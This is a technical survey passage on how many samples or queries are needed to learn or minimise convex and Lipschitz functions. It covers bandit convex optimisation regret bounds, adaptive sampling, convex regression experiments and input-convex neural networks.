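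This step needs no new samples, because the learner already has the polynomial and can evaluate it anywhere, but it does need many evaluations. Suppose that d = 10, L = 1, ε = 0.5, the box runs from −4 to 4 in each direction, and the polynomial is no steeper than f. The proof's grid spacing, ε/(10L√d), is then about 0.016, which gives roughly 500 positions along each axis and 10^27 grid points in total. The actual polynomial can be much steeper and then needs a finer grid. The running time in the theorem is exponential in dL²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

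For functions that only have to be Lipschitz, Lange and colleagues avoid the grid, which keeps the running time polynomial in d at fixed ε. They fit a polynomial while limiting the average amount by which its steepness exceeds L. The fitted polynomial can still be too steep in rare places, so they correct its value at each point using its values at random nearby points. This method needs a polynomial of degree at least of order 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε². The correction does not make the function convex, and Ferreira Pinto and colleagues ask whether a comparably fast method exists for convex functions.

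### Whether convexity could reduce the sample

The sample bound doesn't use convexity, but Ferreira Pinto and colleagues give evidence that correlational statistical query algorithms can't improve on it by doing so. Such an algorithm has no access to individual samples. It chooses a function h, with E[h(X)²] ≤ 1, and receives the average of f(X)h(X) with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. The polynomial fit and gradient descent on the squared error both work this way.

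They prove that any such algorithm needs d^(poly(L/ε)) queries, even with a tolerance as fine as d^(−poly(L/ε)), where poly(L/ε) is some fixed power of L/ε. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so this tolerance corresponds to a sample of size d^(poly(L/ε)). With fewer samples, the query answers are less accurate and the algorithm needs at least as many queries. The exponent of d in this bound may be smaller than the L²/ε² in the upper bound.

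The proof uses a large family of functions that are almost uncorrelated with each other. Each member correlates noticeably with a convex function max(0, u·x), with a different direction u for each member. To compete with the best convex function, the learner has to find something that correlates with the unknown member. But every query can be answered with 0, and each such answer rules out few members. For example, if the family has 10^9 members with pairwise correlations of at most 10^(−9), any function h has a correlation above 0.001 in size with at most about two million of them. If answers can be off by 0.001, each one rules out at most about two million members, so the learner needs about 500 queries. Larger families require more.

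The functions in this family are Lipschitz but far from convex, so the bound applies only to agnostic learning. When f is convex, the lower bound of Ferreira Pinto and colleagues is only proportional to d. One such f is f(x) = u·x, where u is an unknown unit vector. Each observation gives the component of u in one direction, so m observations account on average for only a fraction m/d of its squared length. This argument holds even if the learner chooses the points. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues leave open whether the larger bound holds for algorithms that can average any function of X and f(X), instead of only products f(X)h(X).

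Convexity helps in some cases. *Optimal Sparsification of Gaussian Processes* (Nadimpalli, 2026) covers functions of the form f(x) = max over t in T of t·x, where the set T of slope vectors may be infinite. If w is the average of f under the standard normal distribution, some maximum of exp(O(1/ε²)) planes is within εw of f in root mean square, whatever d and T are. For example, √(x₁² + x₂²/4 + x₃²/9 + …) has w ≤ 1.29 for any number of inputs. At fixed ε, the number of planes does not depend on d, and each plane has d + 1 coefficients. Since the estimation error for maxima of K planes is of order dK/n, this suggests that a sample proportional to d would be enough, compared with d^(O(1/ε²)) for Lipschitz functions in general.

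But the average w can grow with d even if f is 1-Lipschitz. For f(x) = ‖x‖, w is about √d, so the theorem's bound for a fixed absolute error ε is exp(O(d/ε²)) planes, which is exponential in d. The bound is very loose here, because ‖x‖ is nearly constant under the normal distribution and a single constant approximates it with a squared error of about 1/2.

### Measuring the error against L

The Gaussian sample bound depends on L and ε only through L/ε, so the size of an error matters only relative to L. Under the standard normal distribution, an L-Lipschitz function has variance at most L². This follows from the relation for E‖∇f(X)‖² above, since every term except the constant has degree at least 1. A learner that always predicts the mean of f therefore has squared error at most L². With L = 1, a learner with error ε = 0.5 has squared error 0.25, so it accounts for three quarters of the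 variance when f has the maximum variance of 1.

Uniform inputs on the unit cube vary less than normal inputs, so the same L allows f to vary less. The variance of f is at most L²/π², so for L = 1 a constant guess has a root error of at most 0.32, and ε = 0.5 requires almost no data. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues note that their results extend to the cube, where cosine waves can replace the Hermite polynomials. The squared frequencies in the sum then need to go up to only L²/(π²ε²). For d = 100, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 10, so the bound is of order 100^10 = 10^20, compared with 10^200 for normal inputs.

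The bound is polynomial in d only if L stays fixed as d grows. For a function like |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which has L = √d, the bound becomes d^(O(d/ε²)), which grows faster than exponentially in d.

### How the two limits fit together

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, found a formula that covers both limits. They approximate L-Lipschitz functions by weighted sums of randomly chosen functions max(0, w·x + b) and ask how many of these are needed for a root error of ε. Up to a constant factor, the logarithm of that number is the smaller of

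(L²/ε²)·log(dε²/L² + 2) and d·log(L²/(ε²d) + 2).

If ε is fixed and d grows, the first expression is smaller, and the number of random functions is a power of d. If d is fixed and ε shrinks, the second is smaller, and the number is a power of 1/ε with an exponent proportional to d. The formula counts random functions, not samples, but it shows how one quantity can grow in both ways.

That quantity is the number of waves sin(π K·x), where K is a vector of d whole numbers. A wave of size ε has steepness of order ε‖K‖, so an L-Lipschitz function can contain it only if ‖K‖ is at most of order L/ε. With two inputs, there are 13 vectors K of length up to 2 and 1,257 of length up to 20, about π·20². With 100 inputs, there are 64 million of length up to 2, mostly because there are so many ways to choose which four inputs have a nonzero entry. The count grows like R^d as the maximum length R increases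 with d fixed, and like d^(R²) as d increases with R fixed.

The table compares the Gaussian bound with the sample sizes that the minimax rates imply, with L, σ and all constants set to 1. The rates are for inputs on the cube, so the comparison is only rough.

| d | ε | Gaussian bound, d^(1/ε²) | Lipschitz rate, ε^(−(d+2)) | Convex rate, ε^(−(d+4)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10^4 | about 4,100 | 128 |
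| 10 | 0.1 | 10^100 | 10^12 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10^8 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10^200 | 10^102 | 10^52 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10^12 | about 10^302 | about 10^151 |

When the allowed error is large and there are many inputs, the Gaussian bound is by far the smallest, so the rates with constants of 1 greatly overstate the sample size needed. When the allowed error is small, the rates give much smaller numbers than the Gaussian bound, especially for convex functions, but with 100 inputs even 10^52 samples are far too many to collect.

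### Data with few dimensions

A moderate number of samples can also be enough for a small error if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional set. For example, a hundred sensors on one machine may produce readings that depend almost entirely on its speed and temperature. The inputs then lie near a two-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space.

*Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* measures the intrinsic dimension of the data using the doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is at most k if, for any ball of any radius r, 2^k balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover the data inside it. For a straight line, two balls suffice, so k = 1. The intrinsic dimension d* is the smaller of the doubling dimension and d. Data on a flat subspace or a smooth curved surface can have a small d* even when d is large.

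Sparse data, in which most inputs are zero in each sample, can also have a doubling dimension d* far below the number of inputs, though d* is larger than the number of nonzero inputs. If at most three of 100 inputs are nonzero, the data can lie in any of 161,700 three-dimensional subspaces, and a ball around the origin meets all of them. So d* exceeds 3 but is still far below 100.

The minimax rate for Lipschitz functions on such data is n^(−2/(2+d*)). It depends on d* instead of d because the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/d*). With constants set to 1 and d* = 2, a squared error of 0.01 requires 10,000 samples, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand.

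This exponent holds at every sample size only if the data lie exactly on the set. Suppose the inputs scatter around a plane by about 0.1 in all directions. While neighbouring sample points are much further apart than 0.1, the data behave like two-dimensional data. Once the distances fall below 0.1, neighbours also differ in the other directions, and the error then falls as slowly as it would for data that fill the whole space.

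If the set is flat, convexity still helps in the usual way, because a convex function restricted to a flat subspace is a convex function of d* variables. On a curved set, the restricted function may not be convex. For example, on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, the convex function f(x) = x₁ is the cosine of the angle, which curves downwards over half of the circle.

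## Choosing the sample points and finding only the minimum

In many problems the learner can choose each input after seeing the earlier results, and needs only the input where f is lowest. A retailer who adjusts a price after seeing sales, for example, wants the best price and has little use for the whole curve of profit against price. Convexity helps far more here than in learning a whole function from random samples. From here on, ε is the amount by which f at the learner's final answer may exceed the minimum of f.

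### Searching without noise

Suppose f is convex on [0, 1] and the learner can measure it exactly. It first measures f at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If f(1/2) is at least as high as f(1/4), then f cannot fall below f(1/2) further to the right, because its slope never decreases. So the learner can keep only the quarter of the interval on each side of the lowest of the three points, which halves the interval. It has already measured the midpoint of that half, so each further halving takes only two new measurements. If L = 1, 19 measurements are enough for ε = 0.001, and two more halve the guaranteed error.

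Suppose f is 1-Lipschitz but not necessarily convex, and every measured value is 0. Between any two neighbouring sample points, f could still dip by half the distance between them. To rule out a dip deeper than 0.001, the learner needs a point every 0.002, or about 500 measurements, and halving the error doubles that number.

With d inputs, the balls of radius ε around the sample points must cover the cube, which takes about (1/ε)^d points. For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, it takes at least 3.9 billion points.

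Convex functions of many inputs allow a much faster search because they satisfy the tangent inequality f(y) ≥ f(z) + g·(y − z). Wherever g·(y − z) is positive or zero, f is at least as high as at z. If f is differentiable at z, d + 1 exact measurements very close together determine g, and the learner can discard everything on one side of a plane through z, however far away. For a Lipschitz function, a measurement v higher than the best so far excludes only a ball of radius v/L around the measured point.

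Cutting plane methods repeat this step, and *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) describes several of them. If each cut goes through the centre of gravity of the remaining region, it leaves at most 63 per cent of that region's volume. The points that lie at most a fraction s of the way from the minimiser to another point of the cube fill a fraction s^d of the cube's volume. By convexity, f exceeds its minimum at these points by at most s times its range. Once the remaining region has less volume than this set of points, some cut has removed one of them, and f is no larger at the centre of gravity used for that cut than at the removed point. With L = 1 and ten inputs, the range is at most √10, so 76 cuts, or about 840 measurements, are enough for ε = 0.1.

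This does not contradict the proof by Hinrichs and colleagues that estimating the average of a convex function can take exponentially many measurements. Their proof uses two functions that give the same measurements but have different averages, and both functions have a minimum of 0.

### Regret

Estimating slopes from noisy data can take many samples. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and two points are 0.01 apart, estimating the slope between them to within 0.1 takes about two million samples at each. Points further apart need fewer samples, but the slope of f may change between them.

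Trying a point can also have a cost of its own, as when a retailer loses money on a bad price. The usual measure of this cost is the regret after T trials,

R_T = Σ_t (f(x_t) − min f),

where x_t is the point tried in round t. Researchers call such problems bandit problems, after the slot machine. A method with low regret also finds a good point, because a trial picked at random has an expected excess of R_T/T. For convex f, the learner can simply use the average of all the points tried. The converse fails, as Agarwal, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *Stochastic convex optimization with bandit feedback*, explain, since a method may spend most of its trials at bad points and still return a good one. If the regret is A·T^p, then about (A/ε)^(1/(1−p)) trials are enough to find a point within ε of the minimum.

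For Lipschitz functions, the worst-case regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (Potfer and Perchet, 2026) traces this rate to work from the 2000s. To see why it holds, suppose f is flat except for a dip of depth r in one of r^(−d) cells. Checking a cell takes about 1/r² samples when σ = 1, so checking them all takes about r^(−(d+2)). With T trials, the learner cannot find dips shallower than about r = T^(−1/(d+2)). Missing one adds about r to the regret on each trial, which totals T^((d+1)/(d+2)). With ten inputs and a million trials, r is about 0.32.

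The same argument shows that finding a point whose value is within ε of the minimum takes about ε^(−(d+2)) samples. Learning the whole Lipschitz function to a root-mean-square error of ε takes about the same number of randomly placed samples. So in the worst case, neither choosing the sample points nor seeking only the minimum improves the exponent.

Some Lipschitz functions are easier to minimize than others. Potfer and Perchet's algorithm starts with a coarse grid and refines it only where f might still be close to its best value. Earlier methods of this kind have a regret of order T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)), where d_z is the "zooming dimension". It is defined by how many balls of radius proportional to r are needed to cover the points where f is between r/2 and r worse than its best value. That number grows like r^(−d_z) as r shrinks.

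For f(x) = ‖x − x*‖, the region has a radius of about r, so d_z = 0 and the regret is of order √T. For ‖x − x*‖², the radius is about √r, so d_z = d/2. With ten inputs, the regret is then of order T^(6/7), which is not much better than the worst case of T^(11/12), even though the function is simple and convex. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even when the exponent is 1/2, the constant can grow exponentially with d.

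### Convex search with noise

Agarwal and colleagues proved that an algorithm can achieve regret of order √T on convex functions with any number d of inputs, apart from logarithmic factors and a power of d. With one input, their algorithm again samples f at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of the way along the current interval.

Sampling the middle point limits the regret. Suppose T is a million and the learner samples only at 1/4 and 3/4, where the values of f differ by about 0.01. The learner needs on the order of 10,000 samples to tell which value is lower. If f is a straight line, each sample adds at most about 0.02 to the regret, so the total is small. But if f has a V-shaped dip of 0.2 between the two points, each sample adds 0.2 and the total is about 2,000. Samples at 1/2 would soon reveal the dip. Without them, the search can have a regret of order T^(2/3).

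The algorithm samples all three points equally often and keeps a confidence interval for each value. As soon as one of the outer points is clearly higher than another point, it discards the quarter of the interval beyond that outer point. If the three values are still within γ of each other, f is at most γ below the lowest of them anywhere in the interval. Between 1/2 and 3/4, for example, convexity keeps f above the line through its values at 1/4 and 1/2, and that line falls by at most γ there. So until the algorithm can discard a quarter, the value at each point it samples is at most 2γ above the minimum of f.

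Reaching accuracy γ takes about 1/γ² samples, so the regret for one interval is about 1/γ. Since there are only T samples, γ never gets much below 1/√T, and the regret per interval is at most about √T. The interval shrinks by a quarter each time, so the number of intervals grows only like log T.

The constants in the theorem are large. For σ = 1 the bound is

108·√(T log T)·log_{4/3}(T/(8 log T)),

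which is less than T only when T exceeds about 700 million. An algorithm's actual regret may be far smaller than such a bound.

### The power of d

For d inputs, Agarwal and colleagues combined the middle-point idea with the ellipsoid method, which shrinks an ellipsoid that contains the minimiser. According to Lattimore, their regret bound is of order d^16·√T. With ten inputs, this bound is less than T only after 10^32 trials. Most later work has tried to reduce the power of d.

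Much of that work concerns a harder problem, in which f may change after every trial and the learner is compared with the best fixed point in hindsight. Methods that discard regions fail here because the minimum may later move into a discarded region. In 2017 Bubeck and colleagues found the first polynomial-time algorithm for changing functions whose regret is of order √T for fixed d. The regret also includes a factor of d^10.5. Lattimore proved in 2020 that a factor of d^2.5 is possible, but the proof gives no algorithm. For a fixed f, Lattimore and György reached d^1.5 in 2023 for learners that may try any point in space, and Fokkema and colleagues extended this to bounded regions in 2024.

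Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, also achieve d^1.5 when the function changes between trials. Their algorithm draws each trial point X from a normal distribution and observes one value Y. If f has one input and the distribution has mean μ and variance s², then Y(X − μ)/s² equals, on average, the slope at μ of a smoothed version of f. The smoothed version's value at each point is the average of f over a normal distribution centred there with variance s². A similar formula estimates the curvature. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors average out over many trials. The algorithm moves the mean downhill and narrows the distribution in directions where it finds f to be curved. It restarts with a wide distribution if its estimates show that its trials so far have done better than choosing any single point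 in the region it is searching would have done.

Linear functions are convex, and they alone force a regret of order d√T. In *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, Rajaraman and Han (2026) prove a larger lower bound, of order d^(4/3)·√T, for a fixed convex function once T is at least d^(10/3). This answers Lattimore's 2024 question of whether the hardest convex functions could be linear. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under Rajaraman and Han's guidance. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of d^(1/6), apart from logarithms, which is about 1.5 for ten inputs and 10 for a million.

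In Rajaraman and Han's construction, f is a smooth version of the maximum of two terms. One is a bowl whose lowest point the learner has to find. The other is steep and is small only inside a narrow tube, whose direction is also unknown. Outside the tube the steep term hides the bowl, so the learner must use trials to find the tube before it can learn much about the minimum, whereas a linear function has no such hidden region.

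The table compares the number of samples needed for ε = 0.1, with L, σ and all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored. For learning a whole function, ε is the root error with random samples, as before. For finding the minimum of a convex function, the entry is d³/ε², which follows from a regret of d^1.5·√T.

| Number of inputs d | Lipschitz, whole function or minimum | Convex and Lipschitz, whole function | Convex, minimum only |
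|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 316 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 | 10^5 |
| 20 | 10^22 | 10^12 | 8 × 10^5 |

The numbers in the last column grow like a power of d, while those in the other columns grow exponentially in d. Rajaraman and Han's lower bound for finding a good point is of order d^2.5/ε² when ε is at most d^(−1/4), so no method can make the numbers in the last column much smaller when d is large.

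The table gives little information about what existing algorithms achieve. With its constants included, the regret bound in Bakhtiari and colleagues' theorem is larger than T for every T up to 10^40. Lattimore thinks convex bandit algorithms are not yet ready for wide practical use, because the simple ones converge slowly and the complicated ones are hard to implement and tune. When T is below d⁴, which is 100 million for a hundred inputs, a simple gradient method from 2005 has a better guarantee, with regret of order √d·T^(3/4) instead of d^1.5·√T.

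The problem is easier if the learner can evaluate the same function twice in each round. Lattimore gives the example of a drinks company that asks each member of a focus group to score several recipes. A person's peculiarities affect all their scores, so the learner can estimate the slope accurately from the difference between one person's scores for two similar recipes. *Improved Dimension Dependence for Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Variation* (Yu, Yan and Zhao, 2026) gives √(dT) as the order of the best possible regret with two evaluations. For ten inputs and a million rounds, this is about 3,200, compared with about 32,000 for d^1.5·√T.

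### Choosing points to learn the whole function

Choosing the sample points also helps in learning a whole convex function, but only for some functions. *Adaptive Sampling for Convex Regression* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) considers functions of one input and requires the estimate to be within ε of f everywhere on [0, 1]. Its examples include curves describing how people value delayed rewards. Researchers usually measure these curves at about five evenly spaced delays and then fit a formula.

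One algorithm first measures f at both ends of the interval and draws the chord between them. It then measures f at the midpoint to find how far f lies below the chord. For a convex function, this gap is concave and zero at both ends, so its largest value is at most twice its value at the midpoint. One measurement therefore limits the error over the whole interval, which would not work for a function that is only monotone. The algorithm keeps splitting the interval with the largest midpoint gap. With noisy data it repeats measurements, and the final estimate is the convex function closest to the chords.

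Take f(x) = |x − 1/2| and ε = 0.01. The chord between 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.01 above f at the kink, so the learner has to sample between these points to distinguish f from a function that follows the chord there. That takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 samples, but only 2 per cent of evenly spread samples land there, so even sampling needs on the order of 1/ε³, or a million, samples in total. The adaptive algorithm needs on the order of log(1/ε)/ε², which is about 46,000. With n samples, the largest error falls no faster than n^(−1/3) for even sampling and about as fast as n^(−1/2) for adaptive sampling.

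Adaptive sampling gives no such gain for x² because the function is equally curved everywhere. Both methods need on the order of 100,000 samples. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, in general, the number of samples needed depends on the largest curvature for even sampling and on the average curvature for adaptive sampling.

In their experiments on synthetic functions and functions derived from real data, adaptive sampling did much better than even sampling when the curvature was concentrated in a few places and there was little noise or many samples. An ideal allocation that uses knowledge of f did only modestly better than adaptive sampling. These gains are in the largest error. For the average squared error, least squares with evenly spread samples already does well on functions with few pieces.

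### Recovering a convex network from queries

With exact measurements and much stronger assumptions about f, a learner can identify f completely. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compute polynomials. The first layer forms weighted sums of the d inputs and raises each sum to an even power k ≥ 4. Each later layer forms sums of the previous layer's outputs with nonnegative weights, and every layer except the last raises these sums to the power k. The network's output is convex because even powers of linear functions are convex and the later steps preserve convexity. With two layers, for example, the output is Σ a_j(w_j·x)^k, where every a_j is nonnegative.

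Tang and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers every weight of an L-layer network to within δ from

d^(L²+O(L))·δ^(−2e)

queries, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on k and L. Here L is the number of layers. The output is a polynomial of degree k^(L−1), which is 64 for k = 4 and four layers, so fitting a general polynomial would take on the order of d^64 values. In the new bound the leading exponent is 16. That still means 10^16 for ten inputs, before the O(L) term.

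Because f is convex, the inputs where f is below a given level form a convex set, and a random walk can draw points evenly from such a set in polynomial time. Along any line, f is a polynomial in one variable, so finitely many exact values determine its derivatives. The algorithm averages products of the inputs, and products of the derivatives, over the sampled points. It computes the weights of the first layer from the two resulting matrices. It can then find inputs that produce any desired output of that layer, and so query the rest of the network directly.

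The theorem assumes exact values, no constant terms, and layers that narrow towards the output. The weight matrices must also be far from degenerate, and the directions to be recovered must be clearly separated. Noise would be a serious problem for a method that calculates derivatives from differences between values. Fitting the weights by gradient descent remains difficult even for these networks. Tang and colleagues construct two-layer examples in which the squared error has a local minimum that is not the best fit.

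They also show that a kernel method, which imitates the training of an extremely wide network, needs nearly d^(k^(L−1)) random samples. They conclude that well-chosen data have an exponential advantage. But they compare against only one kind of method for random samples, so a better one might not need queries.

### Finding the minimum from given samples

A learner who cannot choose the points may be unable to find the minimum even after learning f well on average. For example, let c be the centre of the cube, let R = √(d/12), which is about the distance from c to a typical point, and let u be an unknown vector whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. Define

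f(x) = max(‖x − c‖/R, 1/2 − u·(x − c)/R).

This function is convex. With 1,000 inputs, the first term is close to 1 at nearly all uniformly distributed points, and the second is close to 1/2. The probability that the second term is larger is below 10^(−18), so even a billion samples would almost certainly contain no information about u. Always predicting ‖x − c‖/R therefore gives practically no error. But f has its minimum, 1/4, at a point in the direction of u from the centre, and a learner that doesn't know u can hardly find a value below the 1/2 at the centre. If the learner could choose its points, 1,001 exact measurements near the centre would reveal u.

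Samples drawn from a distribution concentrated near the centre would also solve this problem. But Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, prove that for some classes of convex functions no distribution helps. These functions take values between 0 and 1 and are learnable, meaning that a moderate number of samples gives an estimate that is accurate at most new points from the same distribution. An algorithm that chooses its own points can also minimise them in polynomial time. With a number of random samples polynomial in d, however, no algorithm can guarantee a point whose value is within 1/2 − o(1) of the minimum, whatever distribution the samples come from. Here o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as d grows.

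*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that each function in the construction depends on a hidden division of the inputs into groups. The samples reveal enough of this division to predict f at almost all points, but not the part that determines where the minimum is. A small average error therefore does not guarantee that the lowest point of a fitted convex function is near the true minimum. Balkanski and Singer also prove strong lower bounds for Lipschitz functions and for strongly convex ones, though they find some classes and distributions for which a polynomial number of samples is enough.

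### Losses that are convex in the parameters

In machine learning, "convex" often describes how a model's loss depends on its parameters. The loss measures how badly a model with parameter vector θ does on an example z. In stochastic convex optimisation, this loss is convex in θ, and the learner wants the θ with the smallest average loss over the distribution of examples. The model's predictions need not be convex in its inputs. For example, a model that predicts θ₁·sin(x) + θ₂·sin(100x) has a squared error that is convex in θ₁ and θ₂, although its predictions go up and down many times as x changes. The networks of Tang and colleagues have predictions that are convex in their inputs, but a loss that is not convex in their parameters.

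The usual method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which chooses the θ with the smallest average loss on the sample. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2024), in *The sample complexity of ERMs in stochastic convex optimization*, prove that every such method comes within order ε of the best possible average loss after about

d/ε + 1/ε²

samples, up to logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters and ε is the excess loss. The losses must be Lipschitz and bounded, and θ must lie in a ball of radius 1. Earlier work had shown that some ERMs need this many. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about a million samples. Other algorithms need only about 1/ε², or 10,000, whatever the number of parameters. Making the sample average accurate for every θ at once would take about d/ε², or 100 million.

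Suppose for simplicity that the best θ lies inside the ball. The excess loss of any other θ is then the average, over examples, of the gap between the example's loss and its tangent plane at the best θ. By the tangent inequality, these gaps are never negative. If their true average is 2ε, about 1/ε samples are enough to make a sample average below ε unlikely. Similarly, about 1/ε tosses are enough to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one that does so with probability 2ε, whereas distinguishing 1/2 − ε from 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.

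This problem differs from learning or minimising an unknown convex function because the learner knows the formula for the loss. Each example therefore gives it a whole convex function of θ, while each trial in the bandit problem gives one noisy value. The learner is also compared only with the best θ in a family with a fixed number of parameters. Convex least squares is a convex problem in its fitted values and slopes, but it has more of these parameters than samples, so a bound proportional to their number is useless.

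A loss that is convex in the parameters θ can allow guarantees without any assumption about the distribution. *Distribution Free M-Estimation* (Areces and Duchi, 2025) shows that when θ is restricted to a closed and bounded set, such guarantees exist, apart from some trivial cases, exactly when one bound on the loss's steepness holds for all examples on each closed part of the set's interior.

Estimating an average shows why the steepness matters. Let the loss be (θ − z)² with θ between 0 and 1, so the best θ is the mean of z if the mean lies in that range. If z is always between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 2 and the learner will succeed. If z can be any number, it might be a million in one case out of a million and 0 otherwise. The best θ is then 1, but 1,000 samples will almost certainly all be 0, as they would be if z were always 0 and the best θ were 0.

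## Experiments with convex and Lipschitz models

The cleanest experiments on convex functions are simulations, in which the experimenter picks a convex f, generates noisy samples from it, and measures the error of each estimate against f itself.

### Simulations with a convex truth

Hannah and Dunson (2011), in *Multivariate convex regression with adaptive partitioning*, compared convex estimates with general-purpose methods on the function

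f(x) = (x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃)² − x₄ + x₅²/4,

with five independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1. Always guessing the mean of f gives a squared error of 11.25. Their own method splits the samples into groups, fits a plane to each group by linear regression, and takes the maximum of the planes. It keeps splitting until further splits stop paying off. With 5,000 samples, its squared error was 0.063, compared with 1.21 for Gaussian process regression (a flexible smoothing method) and 2.92 for a regression tree, which predicts a constant on each of many boxes.

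Full convex least squares did far worse. It took 43 minutes for 1,000 samples and exceeded the 90-minute limit on larger samples. At three of the four sample sizes it could handle, its average error was larger than the error from guessing the mean, once by a factor of more than 800. Hannah and Dunson attribute this to steep planes near the edge of the data. They tried to control these with a penalty on the slopes, but tuning the penalty took too long.

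Convexity does not account for all of their method's success. When they chose the groups in a simpler way but still took the maximum of the planes, the squared error was three to five times as large. The function is also easier to learn because it varies in only three directions, although it has five inputs. Their second function, exp(p·x), has ten inputs but varies in only one direction. Their method's advantage over Gaussian processes was smaller on that function, with an error of 0.0007 compared with 0.0027 at 5,000 samples.

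They also priced American basket options, which pay according to the average price of several assets and can be exercised at any time before expiry. The value of keeping such an option is convex in the asset prices, and the pricing method has to estimate it at each date. The usual approach, linear regression on polynomials of the prices, overfitted as the number of assets rose towards 30, although a penalty on the coefficients greatly reduced the overfitting. The convex fits did as well as the best alternatives without requiring a choice of polynomials or penalty.

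Balázs and colleagues tested their fit with a limited number of planes on inputs drawn uniformly from [−2, 2]^8, with noise of variance 1. The true function was either ‖x‖²/2 − 8 or the same formula with negative coordinates set to zero. The fit used 41 planes for 256 samples and 162 for 2,048.

Full least squares, with bounds on values and slopes, did very well on the quadratic but much worse on the half-flat function, where it fitted the noise and sometimes produced very steep planes. The limited fit avoided this by grouping samples, and was competitive with Hannah and Dunson's method on both functions. The good result of full least squares on the quadratic is compatible with the theorem that least squares is suboptimal for more than four inputs, because that theorem concerns the worst function in the class. Repeating the full fit 100 times at the larger sample sizes would have taken over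 a month.

Senapati and Blanchet compared the full fit with their thinned fit, which keeps only the inequalities between each sample point and its K nearest neighbours. They drew the points uniformly from [−2, 2]^d, with d up to 20 and up to 3,000 samples, and repeated each setting 30 times. The table gives the thinned fit's squared error divided by the full fit's, for 1,500 samples.

| True function | Inputs d | K = 19 | K = 81 | K = 348 |
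|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5 | 129 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Maximum of 10 planes | 5 | 696 | 3.91 | 1.06 |
| Quadratic | 15 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Maximum of 10 planes | 15 | 4.72 | 1.39 | 1.03 |

Keeping 348 of the 1,499 inequalities per point was enough in all four cases. For five inputs, the general theorem requires about 670 if its constant is 1. Functions with sharp kinks needed more neighbours than the quadratic. With 15 inputs, the thinned fit of the quadratic at K = 19 was more accurate than the full fit.

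These ratios compare two versions of least squares, so they don't show how far either is from the best possible error. One test function was meant to be a harder case. It imitates the construction Kur and colleagues used to prove least squares suboptimal, in which about √n affine pieces approximate a quadratic. But Senapati and Blanchet divide each axis into at least two parts, which gives 1,024 pieces with ten inputs and 32,768 with fifteen, far more than the roughly 39 the construction requires when n = 1,500.

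### Delta-convex fitting on benchmark data

*Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* tests its estimator on public data sets of 8,192 samples, without assuming that the true function is convex. One task is to predict how busy a computer's processors are from 12 measures of system activity. The other is to predict the angular acceleration of a joint in a simulated robot arm from eight inputs, with medium or high noise. The estimator was trained on 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 samples and tested on the rest. It was compared with nearest neighbours, kernel regression (a weighted average that favours nearby samples), linear regression, and two methods that combine many decision trees.

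The most accurate version of the estimator was the difference of two delta-convex maxima. It did at least as well as nearest neighbours and kernel regression on every problem except the processor data with one scaling of the inputs. In that case the algorithm stopped adding centres early and fitted too crude a function. The tree methods did well throughout, and the delta-convex estimate nearly matched them in many cases.

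The experiments also show that little can be inferred from the theorem at these sample sizes. Without the final local search, which the theorem does not require, the estimate was less accurate than linear regression. On the robot data, the algorithm chose close to the maximum number of centres, about 776 for 4,096 samples, which leaves about five samples to fit each piece's ten coefficients. The result therefore depends heavily on a penalty on the slopes. Weakening this penalty fixed the problem on the processor data but caused overfitting on the robot data, especially with high noise, although the theorem permits both settings.

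### Input-convex neural networks

An ordinary neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation, such as max(0, u), known as ReLU. In 2017 Amos and colleagues introduced the input-convex neural network, which restricts the weights and activations so that the output is always convex in the input. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, write its layers as

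z₁ = σ(S₀x + b₀), and z_(k+1) = σ(W_k z_k + S_k x + b_k) for k ≥ 1.

Here z_k is the output vector of layer k, and σ is the activation. The weights W_k on the hidden units must be nonnegative, and σ must be convex and non-decreasing. The weights S_k, which connect the input directly to every layer, can have any sign. The last layer usually has no activation.

To prove that the output is convex, let u be the sum inside σ for one unit. In the first layer u is affine. In later layers it is a nonnegative combination of convex functions plus an affine function, so it is convex. Then

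σ(u(λx + (1−λ)y)) ≤ σ(λu(x) + (1−λ)u(y)) ≤ λσ(u(x)) + (1−λ)σ(u(y)).

The first inequality holds because u is convex and σ never decreases, and the second because σ is convex. So each layer is convex if the one before it is.

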